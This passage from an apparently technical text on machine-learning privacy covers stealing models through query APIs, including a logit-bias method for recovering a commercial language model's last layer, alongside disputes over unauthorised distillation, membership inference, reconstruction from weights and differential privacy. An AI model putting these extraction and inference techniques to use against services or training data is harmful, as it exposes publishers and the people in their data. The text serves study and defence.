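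An attacker can sometimes learn about a model from the server running it, as well as from its answers. The oracle in the game returns only θ(x), but a real computer also takes a certain time to respond and shares its hardware with other programs. Carlini and colleagues cite research in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all the model's hidden layers.

Fine-tuning services let clients influence parameters that they can't read. The client sends a dataset, the publisher trains θ on it to obtain θ′, and the client may then query θ′. The client therefore partly determines how θ′ differs from θ, and it can compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker might work out details of a provider's fine-tuning method by checking whether the last layer has changed.

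A client can also use the service to train away a model's safeguards, as a recipient can with a downloaded copy, but the publisher can inspect the data before training, test θ′ afterwards and close the account. A recipient faces none of these checks and can do the same training if it has suitable hardware and comparable training code. The simulation argument therefore also covers fine-tuning services.

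### Recovering a model from three answers

For some models, a client with query access can recover the parameters almost at once. For example, a server might host a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the toy classifier, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The server returns probabilities, and the client knows the form of the model but none of the three numbers.

The model turns z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b into the probability p, and the client can recover z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown parameters w₁, w₂ and b.

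| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the other two lines gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The recovery is exact if the server returns the probabilities at full precision, and each recovered parameter is off by less than 0.001 if the server rounds them to four decimal places, as in the table. A cap of 500 queries would not have hindered the client.

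Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the method works for models with any number of inputs. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitably chosen queries are necessary and sufficient to recover them. This number doesn't depend on how many records the publisher used for training, so a model trained on years of patient records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred records.

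Extraction is harder when the probabilities are hidden, because the client learns only which side of the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0 each point lies on. The client can still locate the line by taking one point labelled "resistant" and one labelled "ordinary", testing the point halfway between them, and repeating. It cannot recover the scale of the weights and bias, because weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 produce the same label for every patient, but this doesn't matter to a client who only wants the labels. Tramèr and colleagues built label-only attacks that agreed with several kinds of target model on over 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that use probabilities.

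### Early attacks on commercial services

Tramèr and colleagues tested their methods on commercial prediction services of the time, using target models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying logistic regressions trained on public datasets took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform. On Amazon's service, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. In all these tests, the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried.

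Tramèr and colleagues also showed that an attacker can use a stolen copy of a model to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people, but with query access alone it would have needed around 800,000 queries to recover everyone. Tramèr and colleagues sent 41,216 queries, used the answers to build a close approximation of the model, and ran the white-box version of the attack on that. The approximation was not exact, since the model had ten times as many unknowns as they had queries, but the reconstructed faces looked the same as those obtained from the true parameters.

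This sort of algebra was hard to apply to large language models, and it took eight years before Carlini and colleagues extracted precise parameters from commercial ones. They targeted the last layer. A language model condenses its input into a list of h numbers, and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to give one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

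As a result, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h lists, the columns of W. If h were 2, a client could ask for two unrelated score lists and then build every later one from them. The attack therefore sends random prompts until each new score list can be built from earlier ones. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, this happened after 2,048 prompts. The same calculation also recovers W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. Many different matrices produce identical answers, so no number of queries can reveal which one the publisher uses.

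OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let clients add a bonus to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. They then read off the values and corrected for the bonus. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered the complete list of scores.

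With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. Finding h cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and extracting the whole last layer cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they found h for $200 and $800 but did not extract the layer, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that every size was correct, and the researchers deleted the data they had extracted.

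OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several such changes, including dropping the bonus feature, adding noise to the scores, and refusing queries that combine a bonus with a request for log-probabilities. The last change would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't prevent it, because they had found a slower method that needs no log-probabilities.

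They saw no obvious way to extract parameters beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. So the parameters of a large language model on a server remained mostly secret. A hospital with a small classifier is in a much weaker position, and if its server returns probabilities, the hospital should write its threat model as if every client already had a copy of the classifier.

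### Copying behaviour instead of parameters

A client who wants a rival product rather than the original parameters can use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a stolen model that matches its target's performance on some kind of task from one that reproduces the target's output on every input. Distillation is meant to produce the first kind. The client computes its own parameters, θ′, from the answers it collects.

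Copying a model from its answers mostly harms the publisher, who loses customers to a cheaper imitation. It puts the people in the training data at no further risk, because the copy, θ′, can't contain anything about them that the answers had not already revealed. But an attacker can also use the copy to find inputs that fool both it and the original, which *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) lists among an attacker's motives.

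Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that most leading providers forbid clients to distil the providers' models. The dispute over unauthorised distillation became international in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were getting around its access restrictions through "third-party routers" and resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

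Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It accused more companies in a September report. The figures used here from that report come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

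| Accused company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
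| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The rate attributed to DeepSeek in July averaged about ten exchanges a second. The figure for Alibaba had grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes an earlier letter to two US senators, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Either the traffic rose sharply that summer or Anthropic had at first noticed only part of it.

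Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US security agencies also made accusations on 8 September, naming six companies that they alleged had extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba had not answered questions from the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond, calling the American allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American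 ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse the same American developers of training their models on other people's data without permission.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's figures. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases other firms in the industry had seen the same actors on their platforms. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of US limits on chip exports to China. According to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), when American officials made a similar charge against Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that nobody had shown any evidence.

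Each count, even if correct, measures how many answers a company collected, not how much its models improved. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, himself suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Detecting copying from the pattern of queries

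A publisher that runs a query service can at least look for clients trying to copy its model. Juuti and colleagues proposed a detector called PRADA, which examines each client's successive queries. In their data, ordinary use produced a roughly normal distribution, and PRADA flags clients whose queries depart from it. It detected every extraction attack known in 2018 with no false alarms.

Those attacks were easy to recognise because the attackers had few real examples and generated artificial ones, often by altering an earlier query in a direction that would reveal more about the model. Ordinary clients don't query a model that way, and an attacker with plenty of genuine inputs, such as a clinic with data from its patients, doesn't have to either. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat detectors of this kind. A client who needs only three answers to recover a logistic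 regression gives the detector almost nothing to examine.

Watching each client separately also fails when one organisation uses many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to Alibaba came from about 25,000 accounts, each averaging roughly 13 a day. That rate would be unremarkable for a single programmer.

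Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. In its example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic says the accounts in DeepSeek's case also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times.

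Resellers make detection harder by mixing an attacker's requests with those of unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. To detect attacks across accounts, the publisher has to pool and compare everybody's queries, including those of honest clients, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk. A clinic that submits patients' measurements, for example, might object to having them pooled.

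Detection also tends to come late. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected answers from Claude, and a publisher cannot recall answers any more than it can recall released parameters. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

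Publishers can also make the answers less useful for training. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that its latest safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. These are the company's own early results. A 99% cut to the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have left about 1.5 million, ten times what it accused DeepSeek of collecting in February.

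## What the parameters reveal about the training data

Someone who receives a copy of a model can learn at least as much about the training records as someone who can only query it, but researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether the recipient can learn more. If not, a hospital that already answers queries with its tuberculosis classifier could hand out copies without exposing its patients any further.

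### How a clinic would attack the classifier

The clinic wants to find out whether a job applicant was in the hospital's training data. It runs the classifier on his measurements and computes the loss, which is −ln p if his strain was resistant and −ln(1 − p) if it was ordinary. If the clinic doesn't know which strain he had, it can compute both. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a low loss suggests that his record was one of them.

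A low loss can also mean that the patient is easy to classify, so the clinic needs to estimate his loss under a classifier that wasn't trained on his data. It can train a few dozen classifiers, called shadow models or reference models, on its own tuberculosis patients and run each one on his measurements. If they typically give him a loss of 0.9 and the hospital's classifier gives him 0.4, the clinic has evidence that he was in the hospital's training data. If both losses are 0.1, the comparison doesn't help the clinic tell whether he was.

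The clinic takes only one number, p, from the hospital's classifier. It could get the same number from a query service that returns probabilities.

### The argument that queries are enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that no attack can beat this comparison, even with the parameters, if training is random in a particular way. Chance affects the order of the records, for example, so the same records could produce many different sets of parameters θ. The proof assumes that the probability of ending up with a given θ is proportional to

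exp(−L(θ) / T)

where L(θ) is the total loss on the training records and T, the temperature, sets how random the training is. With T close to zero, training almost always finds the parameters with the lowest loss. With a larger T, it often settles for somewhat worse ones.

Suppose the clinic knows all the other training records, and let q(θ) be the probability of θ if the hospital trains on those alone. Including the applicant's record z adds his loss, ℓ(θ, z), to the total, which multiplies the probability by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). To make the probabilities sum to 1 again, we divide by A, the average of that factor over the parameters that training could produce without him:

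probability of θ without him = q(θ)

probability of θ with him = q(θ) × exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / A

The clinic needs the ratio of these two probabilities for the θ it has received. In the ratio q(θ) cancels, and the only part of θ that still matters is the applicant's loss. If τ stands for −T ln A, Bayes' rule gives

probability that he was in the training data = σ((τ − ℓ(θ, z))/T + ln(m/(1 − m)))

Here m is again the share of candidates who are members, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the function the toy classifier uses to compute its probabilities. The typical loss τ is an average of the applicant's loss over models trained without him, with extra weight on models where that loss is low. It doesn't depend on the θ that the hospital released, so the clinic can estimate it with its own shadow models.

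With a typical loss of 0.9, an actual loss of 0.4 and T = 0.5, the applicant's probability of membership rises from 50% to 73%, or from 10% to 23%. If T were 5, a probability of 50% would rise only to 52%, because more randomness in training hides each record better.

A clinic that doesn't know the other training records has to average over what they might be. Sablayrolles and colleagues used approximations of this average. The simplest uses one threshold, τ, for every record and flags a record as training data if its loss is below τ. On image classifiers, their simplified attack did better than the best earlier method, which relied on shadow models.

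The result covers only queries that reveal the loss. If a service returns just "resistant" or "ordinary", the clinic learns only whether the applicant's loss is above or below 0.69.

### Looking inside public models

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) tested attacks that use a model's parameters. Three of their targets were published image classifiers that other people had trained on CIFAR100, a standard collection of photographs. They trained two more themselves, one on shopping records (Purchase100) and one on discharge records from Texas hospitals (Texas100).

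The attack first used the model's internal states as well as its output. It was then given the gradient of the loss on each candidate record with respect to the parameters. Training stops adjusting the parameters for a record once that record's gradient is close to zero, so members (records in the training data) should tend to have smaller gradients than records the model has never seen. Half the test records were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

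| Target | Model's accuracy on training / new data | Attack with outputs only | With internal states | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR100 | 99% / 44% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR100 | 89% / 73% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 | 100% / 82% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 | 81.6% / 52% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 100% / 80% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

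Internal states added almost nothing to the attack. Nasr and colleagues explain that the early layers extract general features, which look much the same for members and non-members, and that whatever the later layers leak also appears in the output. Gradients added 1 to 7 percentage points. On the hospital records, they raised the attacker's advantage from 0.26 to 0.37.

The gain on DenseNet may have been larger, because the paper's introduction gives the query attack's accuracy as 54.5%, while its results give 67.7%.

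For the toy classifier, gradients would give the client no new information, because a client who knows the measurements and p can compute them without the parameters. A model must have hidden layers for its gradient to depend on numbers that the client can't see.

These attackers also learned what members look like from half the training set, which a clinic would not have. Nasr and colleagues built another version of the attack for someone who has a set of records but doesn't know which are members. This version sorts the records into two groups and labels the group with smaller gradients as members. On the Texas records it was right 66.3% of the time, still more often than the query attack that learned from known members.

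All five targets were also much more accurate on their training data than on new data. Nasr and colleagues call DenseNet well generalised, but its 18-point gap would count as overfitting under the test that Jebreel and colleagues apply.

Cretu and colleagues found one reason why internal states had been so little help to attackers who rely on shadow models. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Two networks can therefore learn similar features in different positions, and an attack trained to use the seventh unit of its shadow models will use the wrong unit in the target. This mismatch arose mainly because the shadow models started from different random parameters. Using different training data made no noticeable difference.

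Rearranging the shadow models' units to match the target's strongly improved attacks on internal states and sometimes improved attacks on gradients. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs, it raised the true positive rate of a white-box attack by 4.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker who knows the target's starting parameters doesn't have this problem of mismatched units. If the hospital had fine-tuned a public model, every recipient would know those parameters.

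### Why ordinary training breaks the proof

The exponential formula applies to a training method that adds carefully scaled random noise at each step and shrinks the steps towards zero. Most publishers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of records and keeps the steps fairly large. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that the proof does not carry over to this method. The updates from different batches vary more in some directions than in others, depending on how the loss curves around the final parameters. Two sets of parameters with the same total loss can therefore have different probabilities, and the ratio no longer reduces to the applicant's loss.

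Under their assumptions, the best attack gives each record the score

ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)/η

where a higher score points to membership. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and μ is the momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next. The I terms use the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope of the loss changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying a record's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives, apart from its sign, the shift in parameters that would suit that record best.

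- I₁ is the squared length of the shift for the applicant's record, divided by the number of training records.
- I₂ is twice the product of his shift and the average shift for the other training records. It is positive if they point the same way and negative if they point in opposite ways.
- I₃ and I₄ are corrections to I₁ and I₂ for training that penalises large parameters. The penalty is usually tiny, and so are they.

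A model with a single parameter, θ, shows why I₁ and I₂ matter. Suppose θ estimates an average, and the loss on a record is half its squared distance from θ. Each record's slope is then θ minus the record. The other training records are 1, 2 and 3, and the applicant's record is 6. If the hospital included him, θ is 3. The other records' slopes sum to 3 and his is −3, so they cancel. If the hospital left him out, θ is 2, and the other records' slopes sum to zero.

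With a curvature of 1 and four records in total, I₁ + I₂ is 2.25 − 4.5 = −2.25 if he was included and 4 + 0 = 4 if he was not. Because of the minus sign in the score, the negative sum is evidence for membership and the positive sum is evidence against it. Real training stops near the point where the slopes cancel, not exactly at it, which makes the two cases harder to distinguish.

Suri and colleagues argue that a low loss suggests membership overall, even though the loss enters the score with a plus sign, which alone would make a high loss suggest membership. Their reason is that the other terms in the score outweigh the loss, though they admit that their derivation is not fully rigorous.

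To compute this score, an attacker needs gradients and the Hessian, and therefore the parameters, as well as training details such as η and μ. The proof assumes that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped near the final parameters, that training ran long enough for the parameters to hover around the bottom, and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest loss. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold unless the record is an outlier. The theory is therefore least reliable for outliers, such as a patient with very unusual measurements, who may be most at risk.

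### How well the inverse Hessian attack works

Suri and colleagues turned the score into a working attack and tested it on three small models: a network with 32 hidden units trained on 80,000 shopping records, a logistic regression that tells odd handwritten digits from even ones, and a network with six hidden units that recognises items of clothing. The baselines were a plain threshold on the loss and LiRA, which compares a record's loss with its losses under 127 reference models, about half of them trained on that record.

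In the table, the first figure is the AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 is no better than guessing). The second is the share of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

| Training data | Loss threshold | LiRA | Inverse Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531; 1.0% | 0.644; 4.7% | 0.703; 13.7% |
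| Odd and even digits | 0.500; 1.0% | 0.568; 2.8% | 0.542; 2.6% |
| Clothing | 0.507; 1.0% | 0.578; 3.0% | 0.594; 4.1% |

The new attack did much better on shopping records, slightly better on clothing and slightly worse on digits. When Suri and colleagues tested the attack's terms separately, on a smaller set of shopping records, I₁ alone reached an AUC of 0.591 and I₂ alone reached 0.704. Together they reached 0.779, and adding the loss raised this only to 0.791, so most of the signal came from I₁ and I₂, which a query client can't compute.

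The inverse Hessian attack also used every other training record, which LiRA didn't have. Suri and colleagues therefore gave two query attacks this information on the same shopping data, by training 100 reference models for each target record on exactly the other records. The two attacks reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633. Suri and colleagues conclude that access to the parameters explains most of their attack's lead. But LiRA had reached 0.767 without the extra records. An attack that uses its information well shouldn't do worse with more of it, so a better query attack might match the inverse Hessian attack. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much better the best white-box attack is than the best query attack.

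A clinic could hardly use the inverse Hessian attack, which works best when the attacker has all the other training records. When the attacker had only 90% of them, the attack's AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.733. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, the share of members it identified fell from 19% to 4%. With 20% of the records, its AUC was 0.577, lower than the 0.589 of the plain loss threshold, which needs none of them. The hospital has all the records, so it could run the attack. Suri and colleagues recommend it for publishers and auditors who want to test a model without setting data aside for reference models.

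The attack also scales badly. The shopping network has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries, which was manageable. Checking a thousand records took about one hour, compared with three for LiRA. The Hessian of a language model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries. An approximation avoids storing the Hessian, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the small network. On a network with four layers, the approximation reached an AUC of 0.691, compared with 0.843 for LiRA. Changing one numerical setting raised the approximation's AUC to 0.768, but nobody yet knows how to choose that setting in advance.

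### Recovering records from the weights

Every attack so far starts with a candidate record. A reconstruction attack instead tries to recover the training records. The attacker has no record on which to compute a loss, so the question of whether the loss is enough doesn't arise.

The number of parameters limits what such an attack can recover. A thousand patients with two measurements and a diagnosis each come to 3,000 numbers, too many to store in the toy classifier's three parameters. A large network trained on few examples has more than enough parameters to store them. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes a two-layer network trained on 100 small colour photographs. Its last layer alone had four times as many parameters as the photographs had numbers in total. From the trained weights and the starting values of the last layer, the researchers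 reconstructed images that look the same as the originals. They could also do this after deleting some of the network's parameters, but the network had to be larger.

Fine-tuning often uses few examples as well. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports attacks on existing networks adapted with only 10 to 40 images. The attacker trains a second network that takes the adapted parameters as input and outputs a picture. Some of the resulting faces were close enough to a training photograph to meet the researchers' threshold for success. In the smallest case, the training set contained only one photograph of the person.

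An adversary can also search for inputs that the model treats like training data. *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (2025) generates images that a classifier labels confidently, that keep their label after small changes, and on which the loss has a small gradient with respect to the weights. A query client could check the first two properties, but checking the third requires the weights. The resulting images resemble the training data but may not show any real person in it.

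These experiments show that weights can contain whole training examples, but the training sets were tiny. A hospital that fine-tunes a large image model on scans of thirty patients has more reason to worry about this kind of leak than one that trains a small classifier on thousands of records.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a public collection for texts that would have had the same effect on the model as its fine-tuning data, because an attacker can't adjust text gradually until it matches. They need the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which many publishers release. The difference between the two gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the parameters. The method uses the finished model to label each public text, computes the text's gradient, and picks texts one at a time so that their combined effect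 points in that direction.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 10,000 texts for each of three sorting tasks. They then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
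| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The finished model also labelled the random passages, and a query client could have had it do the same. The difference between the first two columns is therefore roughly the benefit of having the weights, for a fixed number of passages. A query client might match that result by having the model label more passages.

The selected passages worked as a substitute for the training data but did not reproduce it. In another test, on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the selected texts were hardly closer in meaning to the real ones than random texts. The attack mainly threatens a publisher who has paid for a good dataset and wants to keep it from competitors. It could affect individuals if their records were already public somewhere, since the selection improved as the researchers mixed more of the real training texts into the collection.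 The attack also needs suitable public text. When the researchers searched film reviews for a substitute for the encyclopedia data, accuracy was 11%.

### Large language models

Morris and colleagues point out that a language model may lack the capacity to memorise all its pretraining text, but can easily memorise a fine-tuning set, which is often smaller than a gigabyte. Membership inference has indeed done badly on models trained on very large collections. Jebreel and colleagues cite two studies in which it barely beat guessing, and others in which it often mistook a non-member for a member with a similar meaning.

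Standard membership inference attacks are weak even on fine-tuned models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.59 for several attacks that rely on the loss or similar scores. One of them correctly identifies 2.2% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If a tenth of the candidates are members, only about a fifth of those it flags were in the training data.

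The claim that queries suffice is weaker for language models, because many services don't reveal the loss. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that many commercial interfaces don't even provide scores such as token probabilities. An attacker who has the released weights can compute those scores and the loss, along with the gradients that Suri and colleagues want.

Attackers have found partial substitutes for the loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents an attack that uses only a model's output text, which it checks for overlap with the candidate text. On existing benchmarks, it matched or beat the leading white-box attacks, although it worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o than on older ones. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate the missing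 probabilities from a model's answers. On three 2025 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, their attack caught 42% of members on average while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. That is a strong result for a client who sees only text, but if a tenth of the candidates are members, fewer than half of the flagged texts will be members. The developers also don't publish full lists of their training data, so it is hard to be sure which texts were members.

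Some white-box methods are specific to language models. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memTrace, which looks for signs of membership in the model's hidden states and attention patterns (how strongly it links each word to the others). Text-only attacks can match the leading white-box ones, probably because researchers have so far made little use of the weights.

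Extraction, which makes a model reproduce its training text word for word, has had clearer success. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) attacked open Llama models using their weights and no prior knowledge of the training data. They counted passages of at least 50 consecutive tokens that matched public training collections. The extraction rate over 500 prompts was as high as 22.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For a Llama 3 model of the same size, with training meant to prevent such output, the rate reached 18.8%, compared with 2.8% for an earlier method.

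Other researchers have also extracted training text from commercial services, so this kind of attack doesn't strictly require the weights. The attacker also can't choose what comes out. Ko and colleagues print one memorised passage that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", which must appear many thousands of times online. The attack reveals much less about a text that appears once, such as a patient's letter, unless the model memorised it.

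### How much of the claim survives

The claim that black-box access is enough has failed as a theorem about ordinary training, but it has held up fairly well as a rule of thumb for membership inference against classifiers. Suri and colleagues report that LiRA, which needs only the loss, outperforms the gradient attack of Nasr and colleagues. The attack that beats LiRA on some data needs nearly all the training records. If the hospital's service returns exact probabilities, keeping the parameters on the server does little to protect its patients, especially since a client could work out the parameters of such a small classifier from a few answers. A service that returns only labels withholds more from a client, and the hospital would lose that protection if it sent out copies of the model.

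The rule also doesn't cover attacks that recover records without a candidate record to test, or recipients who can compare two versions of a model. Nasr and colleagues tested the second case by taking a model trained on the Texas hospital records and fine-tuning it on more patients. With both versions, an attacker could tell the new patients from people in neither dataset 67.2% of the time, and from the original patients 58.4% of the time. A clinic that receives the hospital's yearly update might therefore learn something about whether a patient was treated there and when.

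## A privacy guarantee that holds against any computation on the parameters

Differential privacy limits what any computation on the parameters could reveal about one record. Testing a classifier against every known attack can't provide this guarantee, because a later attack might reveal more. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and publishers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training.

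### The definition

Let M be the training procedure, D a set of records, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. Training involves chance, so M(D) could turn out to be any of many sets of parameters. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible parameters,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S might contain all the classifiers that give a certain job applicant a loss below 0.5. If δ = 0 and ε = 1, adding his record to the training data can make training at most e (about 2.72) times as likely to produce a classifier in S. D and D′ can swap places in the formula, so adding his record can't make that outcome less likely by more than the same factor.

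According to Abadi and colleagues, δ allows for the possibility that this limit fails, and should preferably be smaller than one divided by the number of records. To see why, suppose the hospital published each patient's full record with probability δ and released nothing else. This would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, but with 10,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would expose one patient on average.

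### Why no computation can weaken the guarantee

Let A be any computation that a recipient runs on the parameters, and let T be a set of possible results, such as the single answer "he was a patient". Suppose at first that A involves no chance, and let S be all the parameters for which A's result falls in T. Then

Pr[A(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[A(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

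The output of A therefore satisfies the same inequality as the parameters. If A is randomized, the inequality holds for every fixed outcome of its random choices, so it also holds on average over them.

This property is called immunity to post-processing. The proof doesn't limit how long A takes or what the recipient knows, except that the recipient can't have another source of information about whether the applicant was in the data, such as the hospital's own files. A may compute gradients and Hessians, train a million shadow models, or use every other patient's record, and it may be an attack that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee still holds after fine-tuning, merging and compression, because these are also computations on the parameters.

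### From ε to odds

When δ = 0, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the classifier can multiply the clinic's odds that the applicant was in the training data by at most e^ε. If the clinic starts at even odds, the probability it then assigns to the applicant's membership can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| Clinic's initial belief | Cap with ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
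| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |

In the earlier example, the clinic went from 50% to 73% by comparing the applicant's loss with his typical loss. If the hospital had trained with ε = 1, it would have known in advance that no attack could do better. With ε = 8, the guarantee by itself rules out very little.

The table applies to a clinic that wants to know whether the applicant was in the data. If the clinic already knows that he was and wants to know whether his strain was resistant, the two possible datasets differ by one removal and one addition. The limit is then 2ε, and the cap for ε = 1 rises from 73% to 88%.

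### Noisy gradient descent

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that adds noise. Suppose the hospital trains the toy classifier on its 10,000 records with Abadi and colleagues' method. Each training step has five parts.

1. **Sample.** The hospital puts each record in the batch with a probability of 1%, which gives about 100 records.
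2. **Clip.** It computes each record's gradient separately and shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen length C. The patient with measurements 2 and 1 has slopes of −0.755, −0.378 and −0.378, with a combined length of 0.92. If C is 0.5, the hospital scales them down to −0.408, −0.204 and −0.204.
3. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients, adds a random number to each slope, and divides by 100. The random numbers come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC. With σ = 4, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.02, while one patient can shift the average by at most 0.005.
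4. **Update.** It moves each parameter against its noisy slope, as in ordinary training.
5. **Account.** It adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stops before the total exceeds the ε it has promised.

The classifier can still learn, because patients with the same pattern push the parameters in the same direction. If the average clipped slope is 0.2, it is ten times the typical noise, even though the noise hides each patient's contribution.

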